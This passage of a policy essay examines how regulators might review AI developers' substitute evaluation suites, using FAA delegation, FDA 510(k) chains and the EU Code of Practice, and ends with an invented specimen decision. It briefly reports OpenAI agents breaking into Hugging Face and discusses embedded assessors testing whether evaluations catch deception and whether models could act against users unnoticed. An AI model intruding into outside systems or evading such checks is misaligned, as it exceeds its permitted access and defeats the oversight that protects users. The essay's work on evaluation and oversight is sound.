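Charging developers for reviews is the simplest remedy. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already bills applicants by the hour. At an assumed €300 an hour, a 12-week review would cost €144,000, a small sum for a company that trains the most advanced models. A small firm might need a discount. The fee should be the same whether the claim succeeds or fails, and it should go to a common fund so that no official's job depends on one company's business. Even with fees, hiring specialists would take time, because AI developers are competing for the same people and can pay them more.

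Authorities in different countries could also share the work. If three of them each spend 12 expert-weeks on the same claim, they use 36 in total. If one leads the review and spends 14, and the other two spend three each checking its reasoning, they use 20. To do this, they must be able to exchange confidential evidence and have similar requirements. A mistake in a shared review also affects every country that relies on it, so the checks should be substantive. For example, each checking authority could rerun part of the suite on a reference model that the lead authority hasn't seen.

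Sorting claims by risk probably saves the most time at the lowest cost. If 40 of the 60 claims concern minor changes and take three expert-weeks each, and the other 20 concern serious hazards and take 15 each, the total falls from 720 expert-weeks to 420, which the present unit could manage. PHMSA later sorted its checks on companies' fitness into three tiers and finished most of the first tier within a 120-day target, though the other tiers took longer.

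A claim may look minor only because the developer describes it that way. PHMSA's record on special permits was worst for renewals, which must have looked routine. A reviewer should give a random sample of "minor" claims the full 15-week review, and move a developer's claims up a tier if it finds that the developer has understated a change. Fully reviewing four of the 40 would add 48 weeks, which still fits.

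### Delegation to company staff

Aviation regulators save far more time by letting manufacturers' employees act for them. At Boeing, employees called *authorised representatives* check the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA could not do all this work itself, and these engineers usually know the aircraft better than a visiting official would.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure shows what can go wrong when a regulator delegates too much of its work. The FAA had delegated to Boeing the certification work on MCAS, the software that pushed the 737 MAX's nose down in two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing made the software more powerful in March 2016 but did not update its certification plans. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but the FAA office that had delegated the work learned of it only after the first crash. In a 2016 internal email, one authorised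 representative complained of having "no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting".

The 787's batteries are a more direct example of a specialist's advice not being followed. According to the same former FAA engineer, during certification a colleague proposed enclosing the lithium batteries in a steel container. Managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who found that the installation complied without one. The FAA grounded the fleet after two battery incidents in January 2013 and later required a steel container.

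Representatives can also come under pressure from their employer. In November 2018 the FAA opened a compliance action over "undue pressure" on Boeing staff who acted on the agency's behalf. The 2020 law required the FAA to approve each representative individually and introduced penalties for companies that interfere with these staff. It also barred the FAA from delegating certain findings on critical systems until the agency has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. In 2024 an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against its representatives.

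AI authorities can safely delegate even less. A developer's employee could confirm that a suite ran on the right version of a model, because an official can check that afterwards with a hash. But reviewers should judge for themselves whether the suite matches the experts, partly because an authority that never makes such judgements soon loses the skill to check them.

### Assessors inside the companies

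Another remedy is for outside assessors to do much of their work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model is not enough, because some of the gravest risks arise while the company is still developing the model and using it internally. For example, testing the final version could not have caught OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face.

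Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of three of these arrangements are fairly well known from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

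| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| What assessors see | Much of what an employee sees, including internal tools | A few models and their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, past transcripts and safety documents | Training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed limits |
| What they publish | The results of their risk assessments | Their own report, without results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Public reports, including the limits on their work |

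Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask its assessors to delay publication. It also approves Transluce's staff individually and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

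The first results from Anthropic came in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The assessors agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An assessor that publicly disagrees with its host on such a point has some independence.

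In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions affected important evidence, so readers know that such evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning.

Critics doubt that such arrangements amount to oversight. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is understaffed, that it has close social ties to Anthropic's employees, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR's later disagreement with Anthropic weakens the concern that these ties compromise its independence, but the objection about authority still holds because METR can't stop a release.

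OpenAI's programme has drawn more criticism because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026), and Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might leave Apollo Research unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether safeguards would detect it if they did.

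Transluce's pilot is the most relevant to a reviewer of equivalence claims because it examines how well OpenAI's own evaluations detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. A reviewer could commission the same work on a developer's evaluation suite. If assessors did eight of the 12 expert-weeks needed for each claim, the AI Office's unit would need 240 expert-weeks for 60 claims instead of 720.

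The reviewer would have to set the terms itself, however. It should decide what the assessors can see and receive their unredacted report, even if the public gets a shorter version. Under OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, the complete report goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but, as far as the published terms show, not to any public authority. The assessments would also need funding. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI beyond computing costs and facilities, which protects its independence but would be hard to sustain for dozens of reviews a year. The supply of assessors is small too, as METR's presence at both companies suggests.

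### Whether an understaffed reviewer should refuse alternatives

An authority that can't review substitute evaluations properly might refuse them all and require the prescribed one. This is safer than accepting claims unread or by default after a deadline, and probably better than reviewing everything quickly.

Suppose again that six claims in ten are sound and that the reviewer should be at least 90% sure before accepting one. A quick review passes 90% of sound claims but also half of the unsound ones, so a claim that passes is only 73% likely to be sound (0.54 out of 0.74). The reviewer should still refuse it, so the quick review was a waste of time. If a thorough review passes 90% of sound claims and 5% of unsound ones, a claim that passes is 96% likely to be sound (0.54 out of 0.56). An authority with limited staff therefore does better to review a few claims thoroughly and leave the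 prescribed evaluation in force for the rest.

Refusing every claim does more harm the longer it continues. Developers would stop working on better tests, and the authority's staff would get no practice in judging them. The policy also depends on the prescribed evaluation still working, and an outdated one would give the public false reassurance. In the EU, a general refusal would make little sense, because developers outside the Code of Practice can show compliance with the AI Act by other means, and the Code lets signatories choose their methods.

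A small authority should announce how many claims it can review each year and choose them by their likely benefit to safety, rather than by who applied first or has the most lawyers. Claims to replace a prescribed test that no longer works should come first. A developer whose claim must wait can run its own evaluations alongside the prescribed ones and submit both sets of results, which would give the reviewer some of the evidence it needs before it starts on the claim.

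## After acceptance: conditions, reuse and withdrawal

Once a reviewer has worked on a claim for months, both the reviewer and the developer have good reason to reuse the result. The developer of the overnight suite will want to run it on the next model. Later it may want to replace the suite with a cheaper one, and the easiest argument will be that the new suite matches the approved one. After a few such replacements, nobody will have compared the suite in use with the outside experts. The United States has regulated medical devices in much this way for decades.

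### Clearing a device because it resembles an earlier one

The route is named 510(k) after a section of US law. As the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) explains, a manufacturer notifies the FDA at least 90 days before selling a new device. The FDA clears the device if it is *substantially equivalent* to a *predicate*, an earlier device that is legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the manufacturer's data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. High-risk devices are supposed to go through *premarket approval* instead, in which the manufacturer must show that the device itself is safe and effective. When the institute reported, about a third of devices entering the market used the 510(k) route and 1%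 had premarket approval. Most of the rest needed no review.

The law dates from 1976, and at first the predicate had to be a device sold before then. A 1990 law let manufacturers use predicates that the FDA had cleared by comparison, so one clearance could support the next.

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, whether the 510(k) route protected patients. The Institute's committee concluded that 510(k) clearance mostly doesn't evaluate safety and effectiveness, and can't do so as long as a device only has to be equivalent to any previously cleared one. When device types were first classified, expert panels sorted them by risk, but neither the panels nor the FDA assessed individual products, so a device cleared today may be equivalent to one that nobody ever evaluated. The committee recommended replacing the route. In Cardiovascular Business's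 *IOM chair discusses 510(k) report*, its chair said that the equivalence decision gets "more and more tenuous" as technology advances.

### A hip implant and its ancestors

DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which metal moves against metal, shows how a chain of equivalence claims can fail. The FDA cleared it in 2008 without a clinical trial, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). Each of its three main features resembled a feature of some earlier device, but no earlier device had combined them. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the chain in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) and counted 95 devices. The chain ended in three hips from before 1976, which manufacturers had long since discontinued because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips.

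The ASR XL had the same problem. Its high rate of repeat surgery was visible in an Australian joint replacement register after nine months, and DePuy eventually recalled it voluntarily. US law bars a device from being used as a predicate only if the FDA took it off the market or a court ruled against it, so a manufacturer's voluntary withdrawal doesn't stop others from citing the device.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia and colleagues, 2023) examined the same pattern across all devices. The study began with 156 cleared devices that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021, the FDA's class for defects likely to cause serious harm or death. It identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of these (44.1%) had used a predicate that also had a Class I recall. Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 newer devices, and 50 of the 104 had at least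 one newer device based on them that had a Class I recall. Devices based on a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as devices in a matched group (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

The study doesn't prove that the predicates caused the later recalls, since the matching may not have fully accounted for how dangerous some kinds of device are. Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees* reports that only about a quarter of the predicates had been recalled before the FDA cleared the next device, so a ban on recalled predicates would have missed the other three-quarters. To catch those, whenever the FDA learns that a device has a serious defect, it would have to review the later devices whose clearance traces back to it.

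### The case for 510(k), and attempts to reform it

The Institute of Medicine's committee did not believe that unsafe devices were causing a public-health crisis, and it thought that long use in hospitals gave some confidence in the older ones. But it found the data on devices in use too poor to measure their safety, so its reassurance is rather weak. More recent figures are moderately encouraging. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that 6.2% of 3,194 cleared devices had been recalled, and 0.3% had a Class I recall.

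Eric Henry, a regulatory adviser at a law firm, defends the route in an interview with Schmitt (2023) in *Expert*. He points out that companies fix recalled products, so a predicate may be safe again by the time someone cites it. A later recall may also result from a change unrelated to the original design. Both points are fair, but neither applies to the hip implant, because the problem with its ancestors was never fixed.

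Full review doesn't guarantee safety either. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall hazard of 510(k) devices, and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. Premarket approval is meant for the most dangerous devices, so this doesn't show that 510(k) review is as good. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes another study, of 193 high-risk devices with premarket approval, in which the information reviewers had before approval rarely predicted a recall. A reviewer therefore needs to keep watching for problems after any kind of acceptance.

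The FDA has tried to improve the choice of predicates. In 2018 it considered publicising devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old, but commenters persuaded it that age was a poor guide, because an old implant may have decades of good results behind it. FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023) instead advises manufacturers to prefer predicates that:

- the FDA cleared using well-established test methods
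- perform at least as well as expected
- have no unresolved safety problems in their design or use
- have had no recall because of their design.

The advice is a draft that an FDA planning list describes as still in development, and it wouldn't bind anyone even once final. Fundamental change would need a new law.

### Ten small losses

Suppose the first approved suite detects 90 of every 100 dangerous models. The developer then replaces it repeatedly, and each new suite is 2% less sensitive than the one before:

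sensitivity after n replacements = 90% × 0.98ⁿ

| Replacements | Sensitivity | Dangerous models missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 10 |
| 1 | 88.2% | 12 |
| 5 | 81.4% | 19 |
| 10 | 73.5% | 26 |
| 20 | 60.1% | 40 |

Ten replacements lose about 18% of the original sensitivity (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and the number of missed models rises from 10 to 26.

Comparing each replacement only with the previous suite would not reveal this. With 100 dangerous reference cases for each suite, the first loss of 1.8 percentage points is too small to detect, at less than half the standard error of the difference (about 4.4 points). The gap between the tenth replacement and the original is 16.5 points, or about three standard errors, which the same number of cases can detect. A reviewer should therefore always compare a replacement with the original reference or with a fixed minimum sensitivity, even if they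 also compare it with the previous suite.

A developer chooses its replacements, usually to save money or time, so losses in sensitivity are more likely than gains. If gains were equally likely, the losses wouldn't add up this way. Ten random changes of 2% in either direction would typically leave the sensitivity within about 6% of where it started (2% × √10). The original can also become obsolete, and the reviewer then needs a new validation from scratch.

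### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's Code of Practice has its own rule for reusing an earlier assessment. Appendix 2 of the safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues lets a developer skip some duties for a new model if it is no more dangerous than a *safe reference model*, much as 510(k) compares a new device with an existing one. The purpose is sensible, since a smaller version of a well-tested model probably doesn't need all the same tests.

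The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. A reference model has to meet three requirements:

1. Either it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report. The Office doesn't have to approve the report.
2. The developer must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models, and for others only if the developer has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters. A competitor's closed model will rarely qualify.
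3. There must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable. This is stricter than the American rule on predicates, because a voluntary withdrawal for safety reasons would normally count as such grounds.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own. First, after identifying the risks, the developer must not foresee any way the new model could cause harm that is materially different from the reference model's. This should exclude an agent if the reference model could only answer questions.

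The second condition is that the new model must score no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error", on any of the relevant "light-weight benchmarks" that are at least state of the art. The developer may disregard a minor increase in ability that doesn't materially increase the risk. Some such exception is necessary, because one of two equally able models will nearly always score higher on some benchmark. But the developer decides what is minor. Light benchmarks may also miss a difference that appears only with many attempts or better tools, and if both models score 98%, their scores don't show which is more capable.

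The third condition requires that no known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and that there are no other reasonable grounds to expect such an increase. The word "known" weakens this condition, because a developer that tests less will know of fewer differences.

The developer must also allow for measurement error and missing information with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", but the Code doesn't set a figure. Suppose both models score 40% on a benchmark of 200 questions. If their errors are independent, the new model's true score could be about 8 points higher (1.645 times the standard error of the difference, which is 4.9 points). To be reasonably sure that the new model is no more capable, the developer would need it to score about 8 points lower. With 2,000 questions, about 2.5 points would be enough. A tie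 on a short benchmark is poor evidence that the new model is no more capable, though the condition on scores seems to allow a tie. The AI Office should ask how wide the developer made its margin and why.

### What the developer no longer has to do

A model that qualifies is released from several duties:

| Duty under the Code | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Have independent evaluators test the model before release | Not required for that risk |
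| Give independent evaluators free access after release | Not required for that risk |
| Update the Model Report at least every six months, for the developer's most capable models | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the Model Report | Not required |

The developer still has to evaluate the model itself and submit a Model Report before release. The report must justify the choice of reference model and explain how the new model meets the conditions. The AI Office can check this reasoning, but a developer that makes the claim doesn't have to use outside evaluators, who would be best placed to discover that the claim is wrong. The Office could reasonably ask for outside tests on a sample of these models, even though the Code doesn't require them.

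If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable one or to bring the newer model under all of the Code's duties, including the parts of the assessment it skipped. This is better than 510(k), where a recall of the predicate has no automatic effect on later devices cleared on the basis of it. But six months is a long time for a dangerous model to stay in use, and the developer might retire the model before the deadline without anyone completing the missing tests. The Code's general duties still apply in the meantime. If the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its safety justification no longer holds, it must update the Model Report within a reasonable time and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model.

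### Whether the Code allows chains

Suppose a developer fully assesses model A, treats model B as similarly safe, and then wants to use B as the reference for model C. It may do so only if B counts as having "completed" the full assessment.

The six-month rule suggests that B hasn't completed the full assessment, because the developer must complete the parts from which B was exempt when B loses its reference model. On this reading, every comparison goes back to a fully assessed model, and losses can't build up from one model to the next. A developer could reply that Appendix 3 requires independent evaluation *unless* the model is similarly safe, so B has been through everything the process required. The first reading is stronger because, under its own terms, the Code should be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and reducing risk. But the text doesn't settle the question outright,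 and the AI Office could do so in one sentence of guidance.

Even the stricter reading doesn't guarantee that anyone independent tested the reference model. The Code also excuses a developer from using outside evaluators if it searched for qualified ones and couldn't find any. The developer can then complete the full assessment without them, and its model can serve as a reference for other models, which won't need outside evaluators either.

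Models from before July 2025 are a larger gap, because they can serve as references without a full assessment or a Model Report. They closely resemble the devices from before 1976. The group is small. Commenting on a draft of the Code, the Ada Lovelace Institute cited an estimate that the rules on systemic risk covered only around 25 models. The gap also matters less over time, because a new model qualifies only if it scores no higher than the old one, and the most advanced models now score far higher. The risk is greatest for cheaper models that match the best of mid-2025. By then the leading model already outperformed most expert virologists on a troubleshooting test, and many people would not call such a model safe merely because it was on sale. The AI Office could ask for current evidence that such a reference model's risks are acceptable, since the third requirement already makes this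 relevant.

The Code partly prevents the combination of features that caused trouble with the hip implant. Its glossary says that comparisons refer to a single version of a model, so a developer can't take one benchmark score from one version and another from a different version. But the developer may still use different reference models for different risks, for example model A for hacking and model D for biological weapons. Neither comparison would reveal a danger that requires both skills.

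### Terms an acceptance can carry

An acceptance doesn't have to be permanent or unconditional. Regulators already use all of the following terms, and each has a known weakness.

| Term | Existing example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | An FAA approval of another way to carry out a safety order names the aircraft and paragraphs it covers | Companies may stretch a result, as Kingspan did with its 2005 fire test |
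| Expiry | Zoox's exemption ends on 31 July 2028 | Renewal can become automatic, as it did for US hazardous-materials permits |
| Reporting | Signatories of the EU Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of their model's involvement | The developer has to notice the breach |
| Publication | The FAA publishes its equivalent level of safety memoranda | An agency may not enforce the duty to publish |
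| Reopening | A significant change to a medical device requires a new 510(k) notification | The company is the first to judge whether a change is significant |
| Withdrawal | The European Medicines Agency advised suspending medicines that relied on Synapse Labs' studies | Products already in use may be hard to recall |

*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 11 meshes that had each led to more than 100 later devices. The FDA's database lacked the legally required summaries for six of them, and none of the available summaries presented clinical data. As a result, anyone checking the later devices could not find out what the earlier decisions had been based on.

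To withdraw an acceptance effectively, the reviewer also needs a register of the later acceptances and model releases that depend on it. If the reviewer discovers that the overnight suite misses a kind of attack, it can use the register to identify every model cleared using the suite and retest the most capable ones first. Without a register, it would have to ask each developer which models were cleared that way.

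### Why a change to the model can void the comparison

A comparison applies only to the setup that was tested. Suppose experts give a chatbot 40 for hacking and it scores 38 on the suite. The developer then connects the same model to a tool that runs computer code. The experts use the tool and raise their score to 62. The suite's tasks don't involve the tool, so the score there rises only to 41. The gap has grown from 2 points to 21, although nobody has changed the suite or the model's parameters.

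The Code by Samwald and colleagues treats a model with different tools as a different version. It lists further training, new tools and more computing power during use among the changes that can undermine an earlier safety justification. If a deliberate change undermines that justification, the developer must complete a new full assessment before releasing the change.

Medical devices provide some evidence that changes after approval matter. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* reports that each additional approved modification per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall and a 32% higher risk of Class I recall. The modifications may not have caused all of the increase, because a device with problems needs more of them. Reopening an acceptance after every small change to an AI model would also be impractical. FDA's *Recent Final Medical Device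 Guidance Documents* lists guidance on plans in which makers of AI-enabled devices and the agency agree in advance on some later changes. A reviewer of AI evaluations could likewise agree that corrections to spelling or layout don't reopen the comparison, while a new tool always does.

### A specimen decision

The developer in the invented example applies to replace the 20-day expert test with its overnight suite for all future models. An outside evaluator ran the trial on secret reference cases and included no agents. Of 20 models that could hack, the suite detected 19 and the experts detected 12. For biological weapons, the suite detected 10 of 20 and the experts detected 16. On 24 chatbots, the suite's hacking scores averaged 2 points below the experts', with a standard deviation of 5, which satisfied the 4-point margin. The evaluator had also planted eight unexpected behaviours in other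 models. The experts found five of them, and the suite found none.

The reviewer accepts the suite for some uses and refuses it for others:

| Proposed use | Decision |
|---|---|
| Routine checks during development | Accepted |
| Scoring hacking ability in chatbots | Accepted for 12 months, with conditions |
| Scoring biological weapons risk | Refused, though a high score still counts as a warning |
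| Scoring agents or models with new tools | Refused |
| Searching for unexpected problems | Refused |

Using the suite for routine checks carries little risk because the full test still follows before release. For hacking, the suite detected so many more dangerous chatbots than the experts did that requiring the experts' score would make the public less safe. For biological weapons it detected far fewer, and its success with hacking can't make up for that. The developer still may not ignore a high score, because a suite that misses dangerous models can be right about the ones it flags. The suite was refused for agents only because nobody has tested it on them, and the developer can apply again with evidence.

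The experts normally spend eight of their 20 days scoring hacking tasks, so a new chatbot now needs 12 days of expert testing. The acceptance has these conditions:

- **Control of the test.** An outside evaluator runs the suite and adds secret tasks. The developer registers the exact version of the suite and logs every run.
- **Scores near the limit.** Stricter safeguards begin at 50. If the suite gives a chatbot between 40 and 49, the experts score its hacking ability too. About one in 20 models that the experts would put at exactly 50 will still fall below 40 on the suite.
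- **Continued comparison.** The experts also score hacking in one release out of every four. The reviewer chooses which one after receiving the suite's scores.
- **Changes.** A new tool, a new language or a larger computing budget suspends the acceptance for that model. The developer must compare any new version of the suite with the experts' results and the original reference cases, and not just with the previous version.
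- **Reporting and publication.** The developer reports any dangerous hacking ability that the suite missed within five days of learning about it. The reviewer publishes the decision, the detection rates and its specialists' objections, but keeps the test questions secret.
- **Withdrawal.** The acceptance ends if the experts score a model more than 10 points above the suite in two of the first six random checks. If the suite still performs as it did in the trial, this has only about a 4% chance of happening. It also ends if the developer has concealed a failed run.

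If the reviewer withdraws the acceptance, the developer must immediately apply the stricter safeguards to every model that relied on the suite. The developer can remove them from a model once the experts have tested that model and scored it below 50. The acceptance doesn't cover models that the developer publishes for download, because it can apply the stricter safeguards only to models on its own servers.
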